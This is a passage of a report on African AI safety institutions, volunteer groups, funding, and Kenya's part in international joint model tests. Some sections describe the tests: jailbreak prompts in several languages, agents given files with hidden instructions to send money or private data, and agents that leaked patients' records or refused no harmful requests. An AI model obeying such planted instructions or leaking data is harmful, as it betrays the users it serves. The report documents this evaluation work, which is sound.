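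Most of the 25 languages would be ones that AI handles badly. Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* cites a 2025 study that found major models supported only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy had consistent coverage. A benchmark would still be useful because it can show that a model is bad at Wolof, for example, but an early-warning system can't warn anyone until it handles the language well.

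The proposed system has another difficulty, which Segun and colleagues don't discuss. They want it to detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation in real time on social media, messaging services and radio. Much private messaging is encrypted, so a monitor could read it only by getting into people's phones or persuading them to hand messages over. A government that could get into phones would have the same power to watch its critics that Segun and colleagues warn about in Zimbabwe and Uganda. Relying on volunteers to forward suspicious messages would be slower and miss a lot, but it would be much safer in an authoritarian state.

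The benchmarks are therefore a realistic goal, at least for widely spoken languages. Continent-wide monitoring is not yet feasible, and a working system would be dangerous in some countries.

### The hub's plans and its first year

The university and the Center launched the hub on 28 September 2025, as Julius reported in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025). Shock told the audience that existential risks were important but had taken up much of the world's work on AI safety. He wanted urgent study of election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs. He also argued that systems from abroad often fail in Africa because its data are so diverse, and that tools built for this diversity may be more robust everywhere. This is plausible, but testing it would require the hub's researchers to build such a tool and try it elsewhere.

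Chinasa Okolo, who gave the keynote, called for evaluation in many languages, investment in regional infrastructure and public participation in AI governance. A Canadian official described the hub as one of 13 multidisciplinary labs in AI4D, the British and Canadian programme that funds it.

AI4D defines the hub's subject more narrowly than the white paper does, with AI safety meaning technical solutions that make systems reliable and AI security meaning defending them against deliberate attack. The hub's research plans are closer to the white paper's broader definition. They do not mention frontier models, but they include ethnographic studies of gender-based violence involving AI. According to the UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus*, the hub also intends to develop small disinformation detectors for African languages and ways to red-team systems trained in Africa.

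The hub has three years for research, training and policy work. The UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* gives figures for each, but they are better read as targets than as results, because it names no publications, people or countries. The table compares the plans with what had happened by autumn 2026.

| | Plan | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | At least 6 publications | Applications had closed for a master's fellowship on AI harms, running from 2026 to 2028 |
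| Training | More than 20 researchers from more than 7 countries; places for 15 honours students, 4 master's students and 1 doctoral student | The hub still described its courses, workshops and hackathons as planned in May |
| Computing | A cluster in operation by about March 2027 | Researchers and funders had held a first design workshop |
| Policy | Influence on policy in at least 2 African countries | The hub had not named a country |

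The fellowship is the most concrete result. Its holder will map harms from AI and gaps in regulation, to inform a framework that could work in different African settings. A catalogue of real cases would be valuable because the white paper often had to rely on news reports and anecdotes. Applications had closed by 26 August 2026, the date of a notice on the UCT AI Initiative's website.

AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition* also lists the hub as a partner in a $10,000 prize for tools to monitor AI harm in communities or evaluate AI systems for use in Africa, with entries due in May 2026. It isn't clear what the hub contributed. The Cape Town fellowship's organisers wrote on Manifund that they hoped to inform the hub's research, but the fellowship's work on agents that negotiate for their users or play the Prisoner's Dilemma has little in common with what the hub plans to study.

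The news list accompanying the UCT AI Initiative's *Google grant boosts UCT's AI-driven scientific breakthroughs* in late 2026 had nine items, none of which announced a paper, a tool or a policy change from the hub. A university news list is an incomplete record, and students recruited in 2026 were unlikely to have published by then. A slow first year is normal for a new research centre, but it leaves the hub less than two years to meet the targets.

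Most of the targets are easy to check, but the policy target is not, because "tangible influence" could mean a new law or a footnote in a consultation document. The hub could avoid a later argument about whether it met this target by naming the two countries and the decisions it hopes to affect.

### Shared computers

The computing plan is much larger than the rest of the hub's work and serves many other researchers. In March 2026, UCT News' *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) announced the African Compute Initiative, also under Shock. The university intends to build a cluster of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and have it working within 12 months. It expects about 100 active users in the first year and 300 from at least five institutions by the end of the third. AI4D's *African Compute Initiative* adds that researchers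 will get cloud access through the Mozilla Foundation.

The university already hosts ilifu, a research cloud that has served more than 1,000 researchers in astronomy and bioinformatics since 2015, and the new cluster will use the same software. Researchers with poor internet connections will be able to prepare a job offline, submit it when they get a signal and collect the results later.

The university also claims the cluster will turn Africans into "creators of frontier AI", which is almost certainly an exaggeration. A shared university cluster can test, adapt and train small models, but leading companies train frontier models on far larger systems. For safety research, it would be useful enough to test models that others have released and study their internals.

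Thirty-five experts discussed the design at the first workshop on 7 and 8 May. Rob Simmonds of ilifu told them that a cluster loses most of its value in the first 18 months, so getting a reliable system running quickly matters more than getting the fastest one. Thwani (2026) reported in *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* that the organisers still had to refine the technical design and decide how to share the machines.

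Sharing the cluster's computing time fairly will be difficult. Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician at the University of Cape Town, explained that equal waiting times, equal access for institutions and priority for under-represented groups can conflict. If Cape Town had 60 users and a university in Malawi had one, equal shares for each institution would give the Malawian researcher as much computing time as all 60 Cape Town users combined. Equal waiting times would give Cape Town most of the computing time.

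Safety researchers will also have to compete for time on the cluster. Participants cited language technology, medicine and climate forecasting as examples of work that needed more computing power, and Thwani's account doesn't include AI safety among them. Unless the hub gets a reserved share, the cluster may help other fields more than AI safety.

### The centre in Eswatini

Eswatini was the next country to start something resembling a safety institute. On 27 October 2026, its national standards authority and AICE Africa, which provides AI training and technical services, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. John Kamara, who runs AICE Africa, told the Kenyan newspaper The Standard that countries need institutions able to evaluate and improve the AI systems they depend on.

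The partners intend to train standards officers, auditors and regulators, write a baseline report on African AI standards, and hold a summit in July 2027. They have proposed, but not built, a laboratory to test AI systems against African languages, data and infrastructure. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, the partners will begin with the authority's own operations, including EswasaOne, an AI platform for certification and inspection. If AICE Africa builds this platform, as its role in technical implementation suggests, the centre will need someone else to judge whether the platform is safe.

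The centre will draw on two international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on handling AI risks. A bank that meets the first has assigned responsibility for its AI, assessed the risks and kept records. These steps are useful, but they don't show customers how often the bank's lending model is wrong, and neither standard tests whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack.

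The Eswatini centre is narrower in scope than the institute proposed in the white paper, but further along. Segun and colleagues want a continental body that studies large-scale risks and represents Africa abroad, while Eswatini has a national body that will help organisations follow standards and may eventually certify their systems. Certification would give the centre practical influence that a research institute lacks, because a company that fails an assessment could lose customers. But the centre can't start certifying systems until it has accreditation, qualified staff and validated test methods.

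Both plans depend on a laboratory that doesn't exist yet. The Eswatini centre has the backing of a public authority, but not the other features of an AI safety institute. The Cape Town hub does research, but it belongs to a university and had no frontier testing programme. Kenya belongs to the international network of institutes but has no institute of its own. As of late 2026, no African state appears to have opened an AI safety institute.

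## Volunteer and early-stage groups in East and West Africa

Outside Nairobi and Cape Town, most African AI safety groups have no office or paid staff. A few founders run courses and reading groups in their spare time, mostly online. Much of the evidence about these groups comes from their own websites and funding appeals, where organisers have reason to sound both successful and short of money.

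### AI Safety East Africa

AI Safety East Africa says it received more than 150 applications in 2025 for its first courses, in technical AI safety and AI governance. It accepted 40 people, taught them in four cohorts and gave certificates to the 22 who finished. Mercy Kyalo, who co-founded the group, wrote in *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, a fundraising page, that the learners came from Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. She later gives the number of countries as seven but doesn't name the seventh.

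Losing 18 of 40 learners isn't bad for a free course that people fit around jobs and degrees. But if the group picked the keenest applicants, one might have expected more to stay, and Kyalo doesn't explain why they left. Many more people never got a place. With cohorts averaging ten learners, teaching every applicant would have taken about fifteen cohorts instead of four. Kyalo blames a shortage of volunteers and facilitators. The group had already looked as far as Nigeria for people to lead its classes.

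Learners then began their own projects. Kyalo thinks several have high potential, but the group had neither the people nor the money to help learners finish them. She doesn't say what the projects were, so it is hard to judge how much the field has lost. The learners have probably lost something, because a finished project that selectors can examine, such as a paper they can read or a test they can run, helps an application to a fellowship like ILINA's more than a certificate that mostly proves attendance.

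The founders paid for everything themselves, which Kyalo called "no longer sustainable". She asked for as little as $500 and warned that the group might become inactive without funding. By 30 January 2026, four weeks before the appeal closed, nobody had offered anything. It is unclear whether the group has taught anyone since.

### Two Nigerian groups with almost the same name

AI Safety Hub Nigeria, which started in 2025, sets out plans to prepare Nigerians and other Africans for careers in AI safety and biosecurity on its fundraising page, *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety*. A separate group, AI Safety Nigeria, describes a monthly series of training and mentoring on its own fundraising page, *Learn & Launch*. AI Safety Nigeria has less ambitious plans than the hub but reports more finished work.

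| | AI Safety Hub Nigeria | AI Safety Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Advertised: a free four-week online course, with no results yet | Done: a first training series in December 2025. Planned: one every month |
| Universities | Planned: student-led hubs at four to six in the first year | Done: reading groups at two |
| Events | Planned: a first national meeting of the hubs | Done: a summit it describes as Nigeria's first on AI safety |
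| Partners | Sought: formal ties with training programmes abroad | Claimed: partnerships with Nigerian institutions and foreign safety groups |

The hub's course, APEx, is for students and people early in their careers. It covers the basics of AI safety, alignment, governance and career options, and includes individual coaching on applications for fellowships abroad. The hub was still asking people to complete a survey that would shape the curriculum, so the course probably has few graduates, if any. A counter on the website shows "6+" university hubs, but this looks like a target, since the plan for the first year is four to six.

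Most of the partnerships are also not yet in place. The hub wants formal relationships with several foreign programmes, including MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors. It also wants to host two bootcamps, ARENA and ML4Good, in Nigeria. It lists all of these as programmes it connects people to, but it can do that without their agreement. The hub is also talking to organisers in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa about a network across the continent.

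The hub explains why AI safety matters to Nigerians with examples such as loan apps, medical triage software and content moderation that misunderstands Nigerian languages. These are what Orembo calls deployment risks. But many of the programmes the hub wants to send people to concentrate on frontier models, and a graduate who got into MATS would be unlikely to work on Nigerian loan apps there. The organisers may have chosen these examples because they found that students care more about being refused a loan than about rogue AI agents.

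AI Safety Nigeria is a volunteer group. The head of NITDA, the government's information technology agency, gave the keynote at its summit. Two of the three leaders the group names also work for effective altruism organisations, one in South Africa and one in Nigeria, so the movement still supplies organisers as well as ideas.

Other events require much less commitment. Encode Africa runs online sessions of 30 to 45 minutes for beginners, with small tasks and papers to read. *AI Safety Action Weeks January Edition* (2026) lists 85 attendees, and *AI Safety Action Weeks February Edition* (2026) lists 49. Two months are too few to establish a trend, and such counts often include people who signed up but never came. But the drop is consistent with the experience of AI Safety East Africa, which found it easier to attract people than to keep them.

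### Is the Equiano Institute still active?

Jonas Kgomo, who spoke at the 2023 workshop in Cape Town, founded the Equiano Institute. His original proposal, the Equiano Project's *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa*, described a lab that would train African safety researchers and study alignment, policy and the economic effects of AI. The lab would focus especially on languages with little text for training models. Abungu and OpenAI's Tyna Eloundou were advisers, and the team included Claude Formanek, who later guided the fellows in Cape Town.

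A month after the launch, Kgomo reported five projects and more than 40 researchers, including a few high-school students. All the researchers were volunteers. If each gave three hours a week, together they would do about as much work as three full-time researchers.

Anton Makiievskyi, who commented on the proposal, thought training African researchers was the one goal likely to have much impact, but doubted a laboratory was the best way to do it. He suggested scholarships or approaching promising people directly. Kgomo answered that training was the main part of the project and that grassroots research had already worked in Africa, for example at Masakhane. Later events support both of them to some extent. Equiano ran a fellowship on AI governance and alignment, but in its last progress update Kgomo was still looking for money to pay researchers.

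In that update, which probably dates from 2024, Kgomo wrote that the institute had published peer-reviewed papers at conferences including Data for Policy and NeurIPS. He gave no titles, so it is hard to tell how many there were or whether they were about safety. He also wrote that the institute had trained United Nations diplomats ahead of the Global Digital Compact, an international agreement on digital technology. It next planned to make a version of MMLU, a widely used test for language models, that accounted for linguistic and cultural differences. By then, much of its work was on public services, health and economic development, and less of it was on alignment.

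The Equiano Institute probably still exists, but there is little sign that it has done much since 2024. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The AI Governance Fellowship* (2024) lists the fellowship as active in October 2024, and by February 2026 the institute had posted no newer update on its fundraising page. The Pulitzer Center's undated profile, *Jonas Kgomo*, describes Kgomo as the institute's founder and director and says he is developing a project on the future of work in Kenya.

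### A weekend of research in June 2026

A hackathon is a quicker way to find out whether newcomers can do research. The Global South AI Safety Hackathon ran from 19 to 21 June 2026 in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Apart Research invited students, policy thinkers and complete beginners, as well as developers, to the Zambian site (*Global South AI Safety Hackathon Lusaka*, 2026). AI Safety México, which ran two of the sites, says the aim is to build communities that can produce good research outside the field's usual centres.

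Participants formed teams, chose a problem from a list for their region and had 48 hours to work on it. They could build a tool, design an evaluation or analyse a policy, and each team had to submit a report of four to eight pages to a panel of judges. There were prizes of $1,000, and the best teams had a chance of joining Apart's research fellowship. In Johannesburg, AI Safety South Africa asked teams to respond to the harms most likely to occur where Africans use AI. For instance, a team might ask a chatbot 100 questions in Shona about pesticide doses and count the dangerous answers. A team could do this in a weekend, but the count wouldn't show how often farmers get bad advice.

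Five of the seventeen host cities were African. The table gives the number of projects from each and how many the judges placed in the top fifth of all 216 entries.

| City | Projects | In the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | 14 | 3 |
| Johannesburg | 9 | 2 |
| Harare | 4 | 1 |
| Lusaka | 4 | 0 |
| Dodoma | 1 | 0 |

Six of these 32 projects reached the top fifth, almost exactly the number one would expect if they were as good as the rest. The comparison is rough because each region had its own judges. One Cape Town project received an honourable mention. None of the 32 won the prize for Africa, so it presumably went to a team that took part remotely.

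Nearly three-quarters of the 32 projects came from Cape Town and Johannesburg, where AI Safety South Africa was the host. East Africa's only host city was Dodoma, in Tanzania, with one project. West Africa had no host city, despite the groups in Nigeria, but people there could take part remotely. Having an established organisation doesn't fully explain South Africa's lead, because the country also has richer universities than most of the continent.

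AI Safety Zambia may be starting to do more than introduce people to AI. In May 2026, its *Community events* advertised a live demonstration of attacks on frontier models, which is much closer to safety research than a workshop on prompting. It isn't clear whether the group was involved in the Lusaka hackathon a month later.

### Countries without a known group

General searches turn up no AI safety group in Uganda, Rwanda, Ethiopia, North Africa or French-speaking Africa. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a small group may operate only through a WhatsApp chat, and a search in English could easily miss one that works in French or Arabic.

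Some of these places already have people who could help start local groups. The Nigerian hub's talks with organisers in Ghana suggest that some organising is under way there. AI Safety East Africa has taught people from Uganda, Rwanda and Ethiopia, and Kyalo wanted to appoint country leads, who could have formed local groups from former learners. It also had learners and facilitators from Sudan, which was the closest it came to reaching North Africa.

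Language probably explains part of the gap in French-speaking countries. Most of the field's courses and papers are in English, and ILINA's first fellowship was for people from English-speaking Africa. A student in Dakar may have to read long technical papers in a third language before finding out whether the subject interests them. This would also make it harder to staff a regional taskforce like the one Wiaterek and her co-authors proposed, which would need people who know how ministries work in Dakar or Algiers as well as in Nairobi.

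### Time, computers, visas and jobs

The organisers most often mention a lack of time and money. Kyalo wanted funding partly to reduce burnout among her volunteers. AI Safety Nigeria has relied on its founders and other volunteers, and expects its training to stop or become sporadic without a grant. It also worries that in some months it won't find enough mentors. Its budget includes students' transport fares, which are a small cost for a funder but can determine whether an undergraduate attends.

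A shortage of computing power matters less at first, since a reading group needs only an internet connection, but it becomes a problem when people start research. The African Innovators Series' *Michael Jidael and the Geography of AI Alignment*, an admiring interview with a Nigerian safety researcher, describes him as building frontier AI with limited computing power and no local research community. That is an exaggeration if "frontier" means the world's most capable models, which nobody builds with limited computing power. Jidael came to AI safety from financial technology, where he had seen systems that nobody fully understood make decisions about people's money.

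The fundraisers for the Cape Town fellowship complained about visas, but none of these groups does so directly. The Nigerian hub's plan to host foreign bootcamps would avoid most of the problem, since a student who is refused a visa can lose their place. It would probably also be cheaper to fly, say, two instructors to Lagos than twenty students to London, and fewer people would need visas.

Hosting a bootcamp doesn't address the shortage of jobs afterwards. The hub describes itself as a pipeline into global AI safety, and most of the programmes it wants to work with are abroad. ILINA and AI Safety South Africa employ only a few people. Participants at Condor Camp became more worried about funding as they learned about the field. Jidael has co-founded a company, Nexenda, but someone who has just finished a four-week course would struggle to do the same.

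## Africans in international AI safety bodies

A few Africans take part in the international bodies that test advanced AI models and summarise the evidence about their risks. Kenya has the strongest position, as the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Other Africans advise on expert reports, sit on a United Nations panel or speak at summits. Published records usually show who attended, and often who did some of the work, but rarely whether anyone changed a decision.

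### Kenya's seat in the network

Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Kenya was one of the ten initial members, although it had not signed the statement of intent behind the network. Germany and Italy had signed but were not initial members. The other nine members were the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia. Kenya was the only member that wasn't rich, which was probably part of why it was included. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists inclusion as one of four priorities, along with research, testing and guidance, and promises to share information and tools with countries "at all levels of development".

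The members of the international AI safety network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, represented Kenya and called the country "a founding member", the national broadcaster KBC reported in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The network is a forum for technical staff, not a regulator, so membership gives Kenya a part in working out how to test models but no authority over the companies that make them.

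The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members confirmed the change at a meeting in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is dated 9 December and still lists Kenya as a member. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the change a day earlier in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. The January 2026 versions of two test reports use the new name for work that the members did under the old one.

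### How a country without an institute joined

In August 2025, nine months after Kenya joined the network, Segun and colleagues wrote in their white paper that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. They almost certainly knew of Kenya's role, because their co-author Stephanie Kasaon of AI Action Lab is a named contributor to both of the network's 2025 test reports. Yet one of those reports credits its section on Kiswahili (Swahili) to "Kenya AISI", short for AI safety institute.

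The mission statement mostly resolves the contradiction because it describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", so a country could join without an institute. The white paper lists institutes for only seven of the ten members, omitting Australia, France and Kenya. Thigo's post deals with technology in general. Both documents would therefore be right if Kenya belonged to the network through a government office but had no office dedicated to AI safety.

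In their November 2026 study, however, Adan and colleagues credit "Kenya's AI Safety Institute" with a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but cite no source for either. Two of them, Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek, had also signed the white paper, so Kenya may have set up something more permanent in the fifteen months between the two documents. But the appearance of the name in a test report is weak evidence of an institution, and without a published mandate, budget or list of staff, "Kenya AISI" is best understood as a small team working on the government's behalf.

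### What the joint tests involved

The network had published three joint tests by October 2026. The table draws on the roles that Adan and colleagues found in the reports.

| Test | Subject | Who ran models | Kenya's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model on three existing benchmarks | United States, Britain, Singapore | None |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore and Britain, with extra tests by Japan and Australia | Judged answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis |
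| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud, leaks of private information, cybersecurity | Singapore and Britain, with extra tests by Australia, France, South Korea and the EU | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and judged in Kiswahili, helped analyse the cybersecurity results |

The first exercise was a trial run before the San Francisco meeting. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls it a "proof-of-concept". The exercise included two African languages, Yoruba and Swahili, and the American institute found that the model did much better in English than in either. There is no record of any African taking part in that analysis.

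In the second test, members examined whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. They took 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), and had most of them translated into nine languages. Singapore gave the prompts to two freely downloadable models and had a third model mark the answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Speakers of each language then checked the marking.

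Kenya was responsible for reading the Kiswahili answers, deciding whether each was acceptable and whether the model had refused, and explaining any disagreement with the automatic marker. A full set from the two models would come to almost 1,400 answers. The results depend on this review because, in Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A marker that relied too heavily on the warning could mistake such an answer for a refusal.

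Safeguards in other languages were generally within 10 to 15% of their level in English, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, so a Kenyan user's safety could depend a good deal on which model an app developer chose. But Singapore ran the prompts only once in most languages, few people checked each language, and neither model was at the frontier. Vij and colleagues rightly present the exercise mainly as practice in testing.

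### Kenya's ten fraud tasks

The third test, published when the members met in Vancouver in July 2025, was more ambitious because it examined agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as one for reading a file or sending a message. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third set of tasks was innocent but easy to get wrong. For example, an agent asked to post some tweets might fail to notice that one contained a password.

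Kenya developed ten of the 79 fraud tasks, along with the tools the agents needed. The other 69 came from public benchmarks. Fraud was a sensible choice for Kenya, where many people keep their money in mobile accounts.

In Kiswahili, the stronger of the two agents handled 51% of the tasks safely and the weaker one 20%. The weaker agent refused none of the 29 harmful requests for sensitive information. Even the stronger one shared patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them. Language explains only part of these poor results, because the two agents handled only 60% and 24% of the tasks safely in English, according to South Korea's section of the same report.

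Comparing languages is risky. The stronger agent passed all 13 Kiswahili fraud tasks that contained hidden instructions. In Japan's results for the same type of task, neither agent passed more than 31% in English or 23% in Japanese. The agent may have passed the Kiswahili tasks because it didn't understand the hidden instructions and so never followed them. Kenyan and Japanese annotators may also have had different ideas of what a pass was. The results therefore don't show that agents are safest from this kind of attack in Kiswahili.

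Two other models marked the agents' behaviour, and their judgements on fraud and leaks differed from those of the human annotators in about 40% of the Kiswahili cases. Automatic marking was least reliable in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu. Without people who spoke Kiswahili, the network would have had no good reason to believe its results for that language, so the other members could not easily have replaced Kenya's contribution.

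In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) call the Kiswahili material "methodologically serious" but warn that people may think Kiswahili safety has now been assessed. The July test covered what agents do about fraud and leaks. It did not address the shortage of Kiswahili data on harmful content and jailbreaks that the paper documents. The February test did include jailbreaks, but on only two models, which companies have long since replaced with more capable ones.

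### Who decided how to score the answers

Kenya had much less say over the rules of the tests. Singapore wrote the guides for annotators, ran Kenya's tasks on its own system and led the analysis of fraud and leaks. Kenya was one of four members that contributed substantially to the design of the July test without leading it, and the only one of the four with no record of running a model.

Poverty doesn't fully explain Kenya's limited role, because there is no record of Canada running models in any of the tests either. Adan and colleagues point out that the documents can't show whether a member chose its role or had to accept it. But at a roundtable in February 2026, Kenya's representative, Thigo, said that African scientists could not discuss safety tests seriously without access to the models, and that they also needed the capacity to evaluate them. If he sees access as a problem, Kenya's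 role probably wasn't entirely voluntary.

Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead the testing for at least one type of harm, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models. Kenya, for instance, might take mobile-money fraud. Its team would decide whether an agent fails if it drafts a fake payment message but doesn't send it, and would rerun the test whenever a new model came out. Adan and colleagues also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. The leading institutes would only have to give up some computing time and some control over the results.

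Kenya has so far contributed ten of its own tasks to an international test. This gave it a modest influence on what the network tests, but it has had no comparable influence on how the network judges the answers. No further joint test had appeared by October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether that is changing.

### The International AI Safety Report

Africans have also worked on the International AI Safety Report, whose risk categories the white paper borrowed. Governments nominate its advisory panel. For the January 2025 edition, the African nominees were Nusu Mwamanzi of Kenya, Olubunmi Ajala of Nigeria and Crystal Rugege of Rwanda. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the three African states that had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Chinasa Okolo was one of the writers, and Olubayo Adekanmbi and Jane Munga were senior advisers.

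The report's writers have more direct influence than the panel members whom governments nominate. Panel members could comment on drafts, for example by pointing out that a passage on fraud ignored mobile money, but the chair and the writers had the final say. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so even a comment that the writers accept changes only how they describe the evidence. Panel members can still be useful at home, because they see the science early and in detail and can brief their ministers on it.

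The finished text doesn't identify who asked for what, so it is hard to tell whether the three nominees changed anything. The clearest influence has gone in the other direction, from the report to the white paper.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

African participation in the AI summits has grown since the first one, at Bletchley Park. No African country has hosted a summit in the main series, which has been held in Britain, South Korea, France and India, though Segun and colleagues count a 2024 meeting in Kenya among the safety summits. Much of what Africans have gained from these events has come from side conversations. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Okolo discussed a possible database of AI incidents with a researcher who seems to have been from ILINA, though the automatic transcript of her remarks garbles the name.

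Okolo raised the idea again at the roundtable on safe and trusted AI on 20 February 2026, during the India summit. She said existing databases of AI incidents are fairly thorough, but when she searches them for "Africa" she gets results about African Americans. This is a practical problem because a regulator who wants to restrict automated grading needs examples of students it has harmed, and Okolo had learned about such cases mainly from social media.

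African organisations ran this event. AI Safety South Africa helped organise it, apparently with ILINA. One of the moderators was Michelle Malonza, who had written with Abungu and Adan about the influence of Global South countries. The groups could therefore choose the questions, which Africans invited to speak on someone else's panel usually cannot do.

They didn't get a discussion focused on frontier risk. Thigo dismissed the idea of an AI system "pressing a nuclear button in Africa" and put the chance of models going rogue at zero. The attack on Hugging Face five months later suggests that his estimate was too low, even if he was right that disinformation is the more urgent problem for most African governments.

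Thigo's priorities fit well with Kenya's work in the network. Fraud and impersonation already harm Kenyans, and more capable agents could make both much worse, so the tasks Kenya wrote are useful to people on either side of the debate over which risks to prioritise. Jonathan Shock made a similar connection at the roundtable, where he worried that one person could now build an agent to run a disinformation campaign that would once have needed a team.

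According to Digital Watch, Thigo argued that AI companies respond more to market pressure than to regulators, and that African governments should use the companies' desire for new customers to get better procurement terms. The panellists also advised governments not to depend on a single supplier and to keep a way of getting services without AI. Thigo wanted governments to stop competing to build the best data centre, because he thought this wasted money and the continent needed to act together.

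These suggestions are sensible, but Digital Watch reports no commitment by a government or company at the roundtable. The roundtable gave the African groups an hour with an official who represents Kenya abroad, which is valuable access for organisations of their size. It isn't evidence that they changed his mind, and Thigo seems to have done most of the persuading.

The summit's New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments are closer to what the speakers wanted. According to the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which has called for stronger implementation, they aim to produce more evidence on how people in the Global South use frontier AI, and on safety and testing there. African groups had been asking for such evidence for years, but it would be hard to show that their pressure was decisive, because other countries, including the host, India, had been asking for it too.

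### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly appointed an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 12 February 2026, in a recorded vote requested by the United States, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and will publish a yearly assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, a much wider subject than frontier safety. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda among the countries represented. Okolo, who works for the UN's technology office and read nearly every application, had expected four or five African members but believed there were eight. Eight would be a fifth of the panel, slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population. IDRC, the Canadian funder of AI4D,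 says three of the programme's research partners are members. Nothing published links the African members to the panel's finding on mistranslated antibiotics, which Orembo cited, though they may have contributed to it.

Before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, the African Observatory consulted Okolo, among other researchers, officials and civil society groups, and sent the UN a written submission. The Observatory asked that the panel collect evidence region by region, including evidence of how each region tests AI for safety. It also asked for travel funding, so that people who couldn't afford a flight could attend, and for some meetings to be held in African cities.

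Its most original request was that the UN track and publish whose input shaped the final decisions. This would be awkward for diplomats, who often prefer not to disclose who made concessions. The panel could do it simply, by publishing the comments it receives on each draft with a line on how it responded, as some scientific bodies already do. African members and organisations could then show which of their proposals were accepted.

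## Who pays for the work

Foreign donors pay for almost all the African AI safety work whose funding has been disclosed. The known grants to the ILINA Program and AI Safety South Africa total about $1 million, most of it from funders whose main concern is catastrophic risk. The British and Canadian governments fund the hub at the University of Cape Town, but their announcements don't include its budget. The volunteer groups mostly operate without outside money.

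The table lists every contribution with a known amount. The first figure comes from an Open Philanthropy grant notice and the second from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The others come from recipients, mainly from AI Safety South Africa's Manifund appeal for its fellowship.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
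| Open Philanthropy | Cecil Abungu | $294,000 | Undated, probably 2022 | Fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | ILINA Program | $369,000 | 2025 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | AI Safety South Africa | $117,000 | By late 2025 | General support |
| UK AI Security Institute | AI Safety South Africa | $134,000 | 2025 | Research on evaluation methods |
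| Cooperative AI Foundation | Cape Town fellowship | $100,000 (pledge) | 2025 | Fellowship costs |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Cape Town fellowship | $30,000 | 2025 | Fellowship costs |
| Three donations on Manifund | Cape Town fellowship | $2,530 | 2025 | Fellowship costs |
| **Total** | | **$1,046,530** | | |

The description in Open Philanthropy's notice matches the fellowship that Abungu began running in 2022, although the notice doesn't name ILINA. Open Philanthropy counted the grant as part of its work to build a community of people concerned with global catastrophic risk.

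The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. In 2025, twelve advisers estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to trust each adviser. The main group of advisers recommended $203,000 for ILINA. A second group, focused on fairness, added $79,000, and a third, focused on freedom, added nothing. A simulated adviser that averaged everyone's estimates added $87,000. The total of about $369,000 includes $210,000 that the fund had already awarded ILINA as an advance. The fund warns that some of its recommendations may never become grants.

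ILINA received about 1% of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended that year, and no other recipient is recognisably based in Africa. Still, its share was larger than the $289,000 for MATS, one of the best-known training programmes in the field. This support is recent, since ILINA doesn't appear in the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024) or in its late-2023 round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The table stops before the 2026 main round, whose results the fund expected to announce in September 2026.

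### What the table leaves out

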